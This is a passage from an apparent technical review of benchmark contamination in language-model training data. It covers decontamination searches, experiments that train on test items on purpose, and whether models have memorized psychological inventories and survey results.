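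To check for contamination, Cui and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for 13-gram matches with AlpacaEval and with test data from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and removed the 48 matching samples. There were too many other tests to check, so they advised users to search the dataset for their own test items before training on it. A user who skipped this search and tested on TruthfulQA would have trained on nearly all of its 817 questions. *Tulu 3* later used what it calls a decontaminated subset of 41,635 UltraFeedback prompts. Its team also left out the ShareGPT prompts, whose legal status was doubtful.

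These prompts may have raised the TruthfulQA scores of models trained on UltraFeedback. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where they used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B, an earlier model in the Tulu series, on the whole dataset and on the prompts from each source separately. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of TruthfulQA questions that the model answered truthfully and informatively, as judged by two trained classifiers.

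| Training data | Examples | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0 | 56.6 |
| TruthfulQA prompts | 811 | 55.7 |
| Evol-Instruct prompts | 10,000 | 58.4 |
| UltraChat prompts | 9,929 | 59.9 |
| ShareGPT prompts | 19,948 | 60.2 |
| FalseQA prompts | 2,339 | 60.8 |
| FLAN prompts | 20,939 | 62.4 |
| Full UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 |

Every training set raised the score except the one made up of TruthfulQA's own prompts. Another group had already removed those prompts from the "full" dataset, so the 12.7-point gain from training on it must have come from something else. A few TruthfulQA questions may have remained among its ShareGPT prompts, but training on the ShareGPT prompts alone raised the score by only 3.6 points, less than training on the FLAN prompts did. The 811 TruthfulQA prompts evidently came from the original, uncleaned dataset, because the six subsets add up to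 63,966 examples, almost exactly its size.

A model can train on a test's prompts without learning the answers because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. If both are true and one is clearer, the model learns to write more clearly. If both repeat the same misconception, it may learn to express the misconception better. UltraFeedback contains some information about the right answers, since GPT-4 had TruthfulQA's reference answers while scoring. But a model can learn this information only from pairs where GPT-4 preferred the more truthful response.

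The 811 examples still do not prove that the overlap is harmless, because they may have been too little training to show an effect. In the same study, 500,000 examples from StackExchange raised truthfulness to 67.4, while 60,908 examples from the same source left it at 56.2. With 817 questions, each score also has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between 55.7 and 56.6 could easily be chance. The prompts might also have a different effect in a large dataset than they do alone.

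A better test would add a random half of the TruthfulQA prompts to the cleaned version of UltraFeedback and compare the trained model's scores on the two halves. A general improvement in truthfulness would raise both scores about equally, so a higher score on the half used in training would probably be due to the overlap.

### Skywork and RewardBench

The second case involves RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives a higher score to the better of two responses to a prompt. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, and the larger one reached first place on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the test.

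Most of the matching prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the prompts and the responses. The Magpie method gives a model only the opening markers of a conversation, and the model generates the user's question. The maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. The training and test prompts may also have had a common source, because RewardBench uses tests such as LLMBar that include prompts from Alpaca and other popular training datasets. The team did not determine the cause.

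A script from the maintainers, which looked for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, produced these counts.

| Preference dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |

The team removed the matching prompts from Magpie Ultra. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts but reduced the number of affected test prompts by only 32%, because many of the removed prompts had matched the same few test prompts. The team considers the remaining overlap likely benign. Other popular preference datasets also overlap with the test prompts, so a reward model's ranking may partly depend on which of these datasets its developers used.

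The team then retrained both models on the cleaned data.

| Model | Data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First version | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| | Cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | First version | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| | Cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Six of the eight category scores rose. The smaller model improved in every category except Chat, and the larger one improved in every category except Chat Hard, which contains trickier comparisons. The paper's statement that every category except Chat improved is therefore wrong for the larger model. When the team also removed every remaining match, the results were nearly the same.

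The overlap therefore does not seem to have inflated the original scores. This is plausible because the matching training pairs shared only their prompts with the test. Their responses came from Llama, and another reward model had chosen the preferred ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflict with those in RewardBench, in which case training on them would have lowered the score. However, the team used a new validation set to decide when to stop retraining and reports only one run per model, so some of these small changes may be unrelated to the removed prompts.

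### Comparing scores on matched and clean items

Retraining a large model to measure the effect of contamination is expensive. A cheaper method is to divide the test items into matched and clean ones and compare the model's scores. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, studied this method in detail, and Meta used it in its 2024 report on Llama 3. They define the estimated performance gain as

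$$\text{gain} = \text{score on all items} - \text{score on clean items}.$$

Suppose 400 of a test's 1,000 items match the training data. If a model gets 75% of the matching items and 50% of the others right, its overall score is 60%. The estimated gain from the overlap is 10 points, because the model scores 50% on the items that don't match.

Singh and colleagues calculated this for 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the first Llama series and three from the Pythia series. They compared several search rules, assuming that a good rule flags items that give the model a measurable advantage. The best rule overall counted only the longest run of text that an item shared with the training data. With it, they found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for three rules that added up all shared runs. For the largest Llama model, the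 estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BBH. The developers of earlier models had often reported little or no effect, which the researchers attribute partly to poor search rules.

Searches with n above 8 missed many matches that seemed to matter. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items shared an 8-gram with the Llama training data, but only 33.8% shared a 10-gram. Very loose rules flagged too many items, up to about 90% on some mathematics tests, often because of stock phrases. These matches did not measurably improve the Pythia models' performance.

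Matched items may be easier than clean ones, so the estimated gain does not prove that a model benefited from copies. Well-known facts and standard problems appear on many web pages, so they are more likely to match, and a model would probably do well on them without having seen the exact text. In the example above, if the matched items were easier by 25 percentage points for every model, the true effect of contamination would be zero. Scoring a model that did not train on the same data helps test for this. If that model shows the same difference between matched and clean items, the copies are probably not the cause.

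The researchers introduced another bias by picking the search threshold for each model and benchmark that gave the most statistically significant gain, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They acknowledge that the method shows only a correlation and that it fails if nearly all the items match, because too few clean ones remain for comparison. They also note that a model may be unable to benefit from benchmark items that really are in its training data.

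For opinion surveys, a researcher could compare the Wasserstein distance on matched and clean questions. But questions that appear in many surveys, such as how happy people are, may have better-known or more stable answers than questions that appear in only one. The model might then do better on the matched questions without having memorized any of them.

### Decontamination in 2026

Many teams that release post-training data still use n-gram searches but differ in the details. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, flags a task if it shares a single 13-gram with a test task. The team found no overlap between its dataset and two versions of Terminal-Bench. It points out that a larger n gives fewer accidental matches, but Singh and colleagues' evidence suggests that a larger n also misses more real ones. The result therefore mainly rules out long verbatim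 copies.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a general post-training recipe, takes about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each test item and removes any training example that contains at least half of an item's phrases. This rule is similar to Tulu 3's but can give a different result. In the copied question about the shopping street, the one changed word breaks eight of the 13 phrases, so only 38% match and the rule misses the copy. Under Tulu 3's rule, 60% of the words match, so the copy is found. *Rufus-Air* adds stricter checks for the mathematics and knowledge tests it considers most prone to leaks. It searches for every 8-word phrase in each test problem and uses embeddings to find similar training examples, which are then inspected by hand.

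Other teams add a second step to reduce false alarms. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, uses n-grams to find candidates, then aligns the two texts token by token and removes an example only if they are similar enough overall. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) searches writing prompts, which often share generic instructions. It therefore counts two prompts as a match only if they are identical or share both n-grams and a specific detail, such as a name or title. The search removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. This rule would suit survey data because it would not treat the questions about taxes and bus fares as duplicates just because they share an introduction.

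Searches for paraphrases are also becoming more common. *Optimsyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating synthetic training data, uses Tulu 3's search tool to look for matches by exact text, 5-grams and embeddings. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the estimated contamination was 0% with exact matching and 0.9% with embeddings. Some of the embedding matches may be false positives, since medical questions on the same disease can have similar embeddings but different answers.

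*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the report on two open models, describes a more thorough process. The team first removes text that recurs across a dataset, which would deal with shared survey introductions. It then uses n-grams and embeddings to find candidate pairs, and a language model classifies each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or harmless. The model classified only about 3% of the candidate pairs as severe contamination, so removing every candidate would have discarded a lot of good data.

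The process removed 20,671 post-training examples. They were about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, in 22 of 30 benchmarks.

The team also measured how much contamination the judge would miss, which the other projects do not report. It made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Some had only spelling noise, while others were paraphrases, translations or more abstract versions. The team mixed them with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. The judge flagged 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions, 79.1% of the altered GPQA Diamond questions and only one of the unrelated questions.

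A developer of a pluralistic model could run the same test with survey questions, using paraphrases and translations as the altered versions. Some of the unrelated questions should have the same introduction and answer options as the test questions but cover a different subject, because a search is most likely to wrongly flag these as copies.

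## Experiments that train on benchmark items on purpose

A search can show that a training set contains test items, but not how many points they add to a model's score. To measure that, researchers train two copies of a model with the same settings and number of examples, but replace some of one copy's ordinary data with test items. They then compare the copies' scores on the items used in training (seen items), other items from the same benchmark (unseen items) and a related benchmark.

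If the contaminated copy does better only on the items it was trained on, it has memorized them. If it also does better on unseen items, it has learned something the benchmark's items have in common, which could be a real skill or just a shortcut that works on those items. A real skill should also raise the score on the related benchmark.

### Seen, reworded and unseen questions

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, used matched models to test a method for correcting inflated scores. They fine-tuned pretrained models on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, with or without a small set of questions from TruthfulQA or MMLU. The table gives Mistral 7B's accuracy when each leaked question appeared three times.

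| Test questions | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, contaminated | MMLU, clean | MMLU, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, original wording | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Seen, reworded | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Unseen | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Rewording the seen questions hardly lowered the contaminated model's scores, so paraphrasing a leaked benchmark does not fix it. Contamination raised scores on unseen questions by 59 points on TruthfulQA but only 7 on MMLU. MMLU covers many academic subjects, so knowing some of the answers helps little with the rest. In TruthfulQA, the tempting answer is usually a popular misconception, so a model can learn to avoid the familiar-sounding option without learning any of the facts. This may explain much of the difference.

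When a model is trained on a random half of a benchmark, the other half can therefore be a poor test of how it would score without that training. To check whether UltraFeedback's TruthfulQA prompts inflate scores, researchers would need a comparison model trained on none of them, because comparing one model's scores on used and unused questions could miss most of the effect.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

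Spiesberger and colleagues first measured how common semantic duplicates are in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They computed embeddings for all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. For each test item, they took the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets and had a Gemini model judge 100 of them. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs the first one flagged.

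Every problem in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. The team calls these figures lower bounds because it searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates.

False matches matter too, because one is enough to count a problem as duplicated. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of pairs, checking 100 pairs per problem would produce at least one false match for 63% of problems. The second judge should have removed many of these errors. In a manual check, the judge flagged none of 46 CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or only loosely related, but that sample is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. False matches are less of a concern for the MBPP result, since about 40% of the close matches sampled for that benchmark were duplicates.

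Many of the duplicates differ considerably from the test item. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed but the algorithm was the same. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its match in the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, a solution to the list problem also solves the MBPP problem. The list problem is useful preparation, but it is a standard exercise that few people would call a leaked test question. For CodeForces, the judge could also accept a training problem that supplied only the key insight, so the 76% includes problems for which the data contained a strong hint but not a full solution.

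Standard filters miss nearly all of these pairs, as expected for n-gram searches. The team tried seven methods, including the published procedures for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. None removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates for either benchmark. All seven together removed 0.6% for MBPP, and the five run on CodeForces together removed 10.9%. The test is a little harsh because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which probably removed the easiest matches.

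Comparing items by meaning is more practical when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, about five million possible pairs, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found an ordinary leak in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The model's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, so the leak probably added no more than about 4.5 points. The score had risen more than twice as much during DPO, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no duplicates in the data for that stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

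### Training on half of a benchmark

The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of each benchmark. For MuSR, it used murder mysteries that a program had generated from logic trees. The team made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing details that did not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The MuSR results are for the most heavily altered stories, and the ZebraLogic results are for paraphrased puzzles. The baseline for both halves is the score before training.

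| Benchmark (control) | Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
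| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised scores by about 20 points on the seen and unseen halves alike. Memorized answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half. The mysteries all follow one plan, with two suspects and clues about means, motive and opportunity, so learning to solve 125 of them teaches a model to solve the others.

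Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, so the stories may have been too hard for an improvement to show. ARC-Challenge, another control, consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The only control that closely resembles its benchmark is HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, which looks more like a general improvement in programming than a gain specific to MBPP.

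Part of the MuSR gain may come from the worked solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Opus scored 91.6% on these mysteries, and models trained on its solutions reached about 86%. Models trained on solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 84.0%, reached about 82%. No run used Opus's reasoning about other kinds of problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the duplicates from the effect of a better teacher.

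The team also trained on the non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were closest to those of the test items. This hardly changed scores on MuSR and MBPP, and the team concludes that a similar topic is not enough to change them. But for MuSR, the closest texts were not very similar, and a manual check found nothing in them like a MuSR problem. The MBPP comparison is fairer, but the difference is under 5 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 on each score.

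### Duplicates at an estimated natural rate

Developers don't normally train only on test problems, so the team ran another experiment with a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a test item were duplicates of it, or roughly 4 duplicates per test item in every 10,000 training examples. To apply that rate to MuSR, the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. It then trained three pretrained models for ten passes through the data.

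| Model | Items | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. It would also be hard to detect from the scores alone, because Qwen3.5 then did only 3 points better on seen items than on unseen ones, compared with 25 points better after training on exact duplicates.

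The Olmo result is less solid than the other two. After five passes, the clean and contaminated models were level on unseen items. By the tenth, the clean model's score had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%, and that drop accounts for more than half of the final gap. Both Qwen models, by contrast, showed a significant gain after five passes.

Calling the dose "natural" is also generous. It is based on MBPP's elementary Python exercises, which are very common in training data, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Because the team duplicated 125 items at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The experiment gives a reasonable idea of what happens when a benchmark's problems are as common as MBPP's, but not of the effect on a typical benchmark.

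### Contaminating a reasoning model

Models that write out long chains of reasoning can also score much higher after training on test items. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions and averaged its scores across six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training data | Total examples | Average score |
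|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15,000 | 42.47 |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks | 13,735 | 53.27 |
| Clean | 1.2 million | 61.18 |

The contaminated model beat the 15,000-example model by 10.8 points despite training on a third fewer clean examples, so this comparison probably understates the effect of contamination. In the team's main experiment, the same starting model scored 38.41 after training on 10,000 clean examples alone, nearly 15 points below the contaminated model.

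The average gives equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes. Two of them, the 2024 and 2025 editions of the US mathematics contest AIME, have only 30 problems each but account for 45% of the 10.8-point gain. The model was trained on a solution to every AIME problem, and most of these solutions were correct, but it still solved only 40% of each set. A solution can run to thousands of words, and the model evidently did not memorize it well enough to repeat it. Wang and colleagues suggest that, instead of memorizing such solutions, reasoning models learn knowledge and methods from them that would also help with similar problems.

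In the main experiment, the team used half of each benchmark and varied when in training the questions appeared. Including them in SFT raised the average from 38.4 to 47.2. Including them only in a short round of GRPO gave 39.7, compared with 40.5 for GRPO on clean problems. In SFT the model sees a full solution, whereas in GRPO it learns only whether its own answer was right, so a few dozen GRPO updates may have been too few for the questions to raise the average.

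The gain from SFT lasted through further training. After GRPO on clean problems, the contaminated model scored 45.6, about 5 points above the clean model after the same GRPO. (The paper's figure of 7.1 compares it with the clean model before GRPO.) Four more passes of SFT on clean data left the contaminated model at 47.5, slightly above where it had started. Methods that detect contamination from a model's behavior became less reliable after GRPO, so their failure to find contamination is not good evidence that a model's score is sound.

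### When a model forgets test items

Other experiments show that the effect of contamination can disappear completely. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted exact copies of questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data. They measured training in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. A 774-million-parameter model trained on that amount scored 49% on unseen questions and 65% on questions that had appeared four times.

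In another run, a model with 124 million parameters was trained on the questions early and then on about five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text. By the end, it did no better on those questions than on unseen ones, even when the questions had appeared 144 times. The effect also faded in a larger model, OLMo 7B. Adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through its pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain was gone 25,000 updates later.

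Forgetting depends on new data. When the team had the small model reread the same 100 million tokens instead, part of the effect remained. It also depends on the training settings. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With learning rate $\gamma_i$ at update $i$ and decay $\lambda$, the share of an early update that survives $T$ later ones is

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda) \approx e^{-\lambda\sum_i \gamma_i}.$$

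In the team's tests, models forgot test questions faster than this share fell. By that standard, OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of pretraining, and Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10%.

A short fine-tuning stage is too small to have the same effect. Wang and colleagues' four extra passes come to roughly 300 updates at their usual batch size. With their learning rate of 0.00004 and a typical weight decay of 0.1, the formula would give a loss of about 0.1%, and they actually set weight decay to zero. Models can forget without weight decay, but 300 updates are very few compared with the 25,000 in the OLMo experiment. Bordt and colleagues also distinguish long pretraining on new text from fine-tuning on small datasets.

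When training ends with a short fine-tuning stage, forgetting therefore helps only with test items the model saw much earlier. A question that appeared once in the first half of pretraining has probably lost its effect before fine-tuning begins, but one in the fine-tuning data has not, because little or no training follows it. Developers of pluralistic models usually train on their mixture last, so they can't count on forgetting to remove the effect of test items in it. Spectrum Tuning has some protection of a different kind because it passes through its data only once.

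Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies. If a model has instead learned how a kind of puzzle works, later examples of that kind could preserve the skill even after the model has forgotten any particular item.

### Practice without any copied items

A developer could raise a model's MuSR score without using any test items by writing new murder mysteries on the same plan and training on them. Contamination may not be the right word for this, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. As the background section explained, they found that newer base models' large lead over older ones on MMLU and GSM8K almost vanished once every model had the same task-specific training.

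For multiple-choice questions, the practice material was about 100,000 examples from the training sets of other benchmarks. For mathematics, it was about 600,000 worked problems. Every model trained on the material for three passes. To estimate the lead, the team fitted

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat chance, $r$ is the chance score, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The lead is $\theta$. Practice helped the older models far more, and some jumped from chance level to gains of more than 10 points.

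The newer models might have differed in other ways, so the team recreated their lead using only older models. It trained one group on practice data for a single pass and left the other unchanged. The trained group then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real lead. After both groups were trained further on practice data, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

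Another experiment makes memorized test items an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead. In the usual version of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions were the same, so a model that had memorized them should have had an advantage in both formats.

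Unequal practice also distorts rankings. Some model families looked clearly better than others before the adjustment but not after it. The team found similar results on five more benchmarks, including MuSR and GPQA, and with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

Equal practice controls well for familiarity with a task, but it doesn't remove memorized items. A model that has seen the test questions could keep its advantage, as Wang and colleagues' contaminated model did through four more passes of clean training. A careful comparison therefore also needs a search for duplicates between the training data and the test.

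Choosing the practice material is harder for opinion data. Training on ordinary benchmark questions teaches models the format, but in the Spectrum experiments it also made them match populations less well. Training on survey questions avoids that problem, but it teaches some of what a pluralistic mixture is supposed to teach. A developer could still train every model on the same few thousand survey answers, from a source that none of them had trained on, before comparing them on another survey. If a model trained on a large mixture then lost its lead, those few thousand answers would have been enough to match it on that test.

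## Memorized questionnaires and the choice of held-out data

A comparison on a new survey is fair only if the survey is new to the models. For a mathematics test, researchers can check this by searching for copies of the problems and solutions. Opinion questions have no correct answers, but a model may still have seen material that gives it an advantage.

### What can leak when no answer is correct

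The most direct leak comes from published results, since survey organizations print the percentages for their questions, often with a breakdown by party, age or country. A model that has memorized one sentence from Pew's report on false information can state that 51% of US adults favor government restrictions, even if it can't estimate anything else about American opinion. Suppose a model's estimates are off by 12 percentage points on average, and it memorizes the exact results for a quarter of the test questions. Its average error falls to 9 points, a 25% improvement, although its other estimates are no better.

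Memorizing survey percentages can lower a model's score on a newer survey because the percentages, unlike the solution to an equation, can go out of date. Democrats' support for those restrictions fell from 70% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, so a model that had memorized the older figure would be 12 points off.

The wording of a question reveals less. A model trained on a questionnaire without its results can learn the phrasing and the answer options, but not what people chose. Psychological questionnaires, called inventories, also come with a scoring key, which assigns each item to a trait and gives the points for each answer. For example, an inventory might include "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", with a key that adds points for extraversion when someone agrees with the first or disagrees with the second. A model trained on the key can learn that the two answers should be opposites.

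This helps most when the model is given the same person's other answers. If someone strongly agrees that they are talkative, their answer about being quiet is nearly determined. A test that provides the first answer and holds out the second mostly measures whether the model can identify opposites. Ziaei's personas had a related problem, because they included summaries calculated partly from the test answers.

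### What models know about psychological inventories

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested whether 21 models could recall the items and scoring of four inventories and choose answers that produced a target score. The inventories were the BFI-44 (personality), the PVQ-40 (values), the MFQ (moral concerns) and the SD-3 (traits such as narcissism).

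| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an item, given its number | 0.31 similarity | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% correct | 79% | No known guessing rate |
| Match an item to its trait | 0.94 F1 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the points for each answer | Off by 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
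| Choose the answer for a target score | Off by 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The similarity score in the top row measures how close the embeddings of the real item and the model's version are, so a close paraphrase also scores well.

When asked to write items, the average model scored no higher than a short definition of the trait would have. GPT-5 clearly did better, especially on the BFI-44, where its similarity was 0.67. The task may also miss some knowledge, because a model that had memorized all the items but not their order would write the wrong ones.

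The keyword task avoids that problem. In "I see myself as someone who is reserved", dozens of adjectives could replace the last word, so a correct answer suggests that the model has seen the item. But in other items the word may be easy to guess. As a rough floor, Han and colleagues used the 10th-percentile success rate among their models, which was 16% for the BFI-44 and 41% for the PVQ-40. The average success rates were 34% and 57%, so the models exceeded the two floors by similar amounts, 18 and 16 percentage points.

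The scoring results are much weaker evidence of memorization. The prompt contained the item and the list of traits, so a model could match "talkative" with extraversion from the meaning of the words alone. A model could also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Llama 3.1 405B was off by 2.25 points on the BFI-44, which is worse than guessing. Scoring every item backwards would give an error of 2.4, so the model may have applied the right scale in reverse.

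Hitting a target score doesn't require memorization either, since the prompt named the trait and listed the options. Qwen3 14B was among the worst at recalling items, with a similarity of 0.20, but missed its targets by only 0.15 points. GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.40 and missed by 0.77 points. Across the 21 models, the correlation between recall and target error is about −0.43, and general ability could explain much of that.

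These findings matter most to researchers who use inventories to measure a model's own personality, because a capable model can produce whatever profile it is prompted to produce. They matter less for tests of whether a model matches a population, because memorization would inflate scores on such a test only if the model had memorized the share of people who chose each answer, and none of the tasks tested for that.

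### Have models memorized survey results?

SimBench tests exactly that kind of prediction. For this benchmark, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral choices and other judgments. The score compares a model's predicted shares $Q$ with the human shares $P$ and with equal shares for every option, $U$:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

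TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For the invented question that people answer 50/30/20, a model that predicts 80/15/5 has a TVD of 0.30, while equal shares have a TVD of 0.167. The model therefore scores 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.167), or about −80. In practice, the team averages the denominator over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and the best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

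Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination, but they give four reasons to think it has little effect on these scores.

SimBench notes that nearly all its source data are in specialized statistical files in academic archives, which ordinary web scraping cannot read as text. This is a good reason to doubt that models have read individual respondents' answers. The argument doesn't apply to the published percentages, which appear in reports and news articles. It will also be weaker for future models, because SimBench puts the calculated shares online in a convenient format.

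The team also argues that a model would have to combine thousands of individual answers into shares for a specific group, such as women in Slovakia, and that this is much harder than recalling a fact. But 7,167 of the benchmark's 13,510 test cases cover a dataset's whole sample, and survey organizations often publish those totals, along with some group results, as Pew did for Democrats and Republicans. Combining individual answers takes no special skill either, because ordinary next-token training on many of them already pushes a model toward the shares.

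Models scored lower when the prompt specified a group than when they predicted the whole population's answers to the same questions. For the five best models, the drop was between 1.3 and 4.6 points. A model that had memorized only the population totals would show this drop, but so would a model that had memorized nothing, because the team selected questions for their large differences between groups.

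Another argument concerns OpinionQA, one of the datasets most likely to be in training data. Even the best models scored only about 60 on it, and Hu and colleagues would expect a model that had memorized the answers to score close to 100. This rules out nearly complete memorization, but not partial memorization. If a model has memorized a share $m$ of the questions perfectly and scores 40 on the rest, its total is

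$$100m + 40(1-m) = 60,$$

which gives $m = 1/3$. A score of 60 is therefore compatible with having memorized a third of the questions.

Their last reason is that scores rise steadily with model size across many datasets, which they consider a sign of real ability. But larger models also memorize more. In the inventory study, similarity on the item-writing task rose from 0.21 to 0.30 to 0.36 across the three sizes of GPT-4.1, and from 0.28 to 0.43 to 0.56 across those of GPT-5. SimBench scores also correlate strongly with scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (0.94 across eight models), and much less with competition mathematics (0.48). A model with wide knowledge probably understands people better, but it was probably also trained on more survey reports.

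Together these arguments make it unlikely that memorization explains most of the scores, but they can't show how much it adds. A more direct test would compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. Researchers could also check errors on questions that a survey repeats. If people's answers have changed but the model's estimates cluster around the old published figures, the model is probably recalling them. Bafna and colleagues avoided the problem by registering a model's predictions before anyone had answered the survey.

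### Levels of held-out data

Held-out data support different claims depending on what a researcher holds out.

| Held out | What the model may still have seen | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Some of a person's answers | The same person's other answers | The model can fill in missing answers for people it has data on |
| Respondents | Other people's answers to the same questions | It can predict how new people will answer familiar questions |
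| Questions | Other questions from the same survey, often with the same respondents | It can predict opinions on new questions in a similar survey |
| A survey wave (one round of a repeated survey) | Earlier rounds, often with the same questions | It can predict opinions at another time |
| A survey organization | Other organizations' surveys on the same subjects | Its success does not depend on one organization's wording and methods |
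| A type of task | Only other types of task | It has learned something about how people differ that carries over to other tasks |

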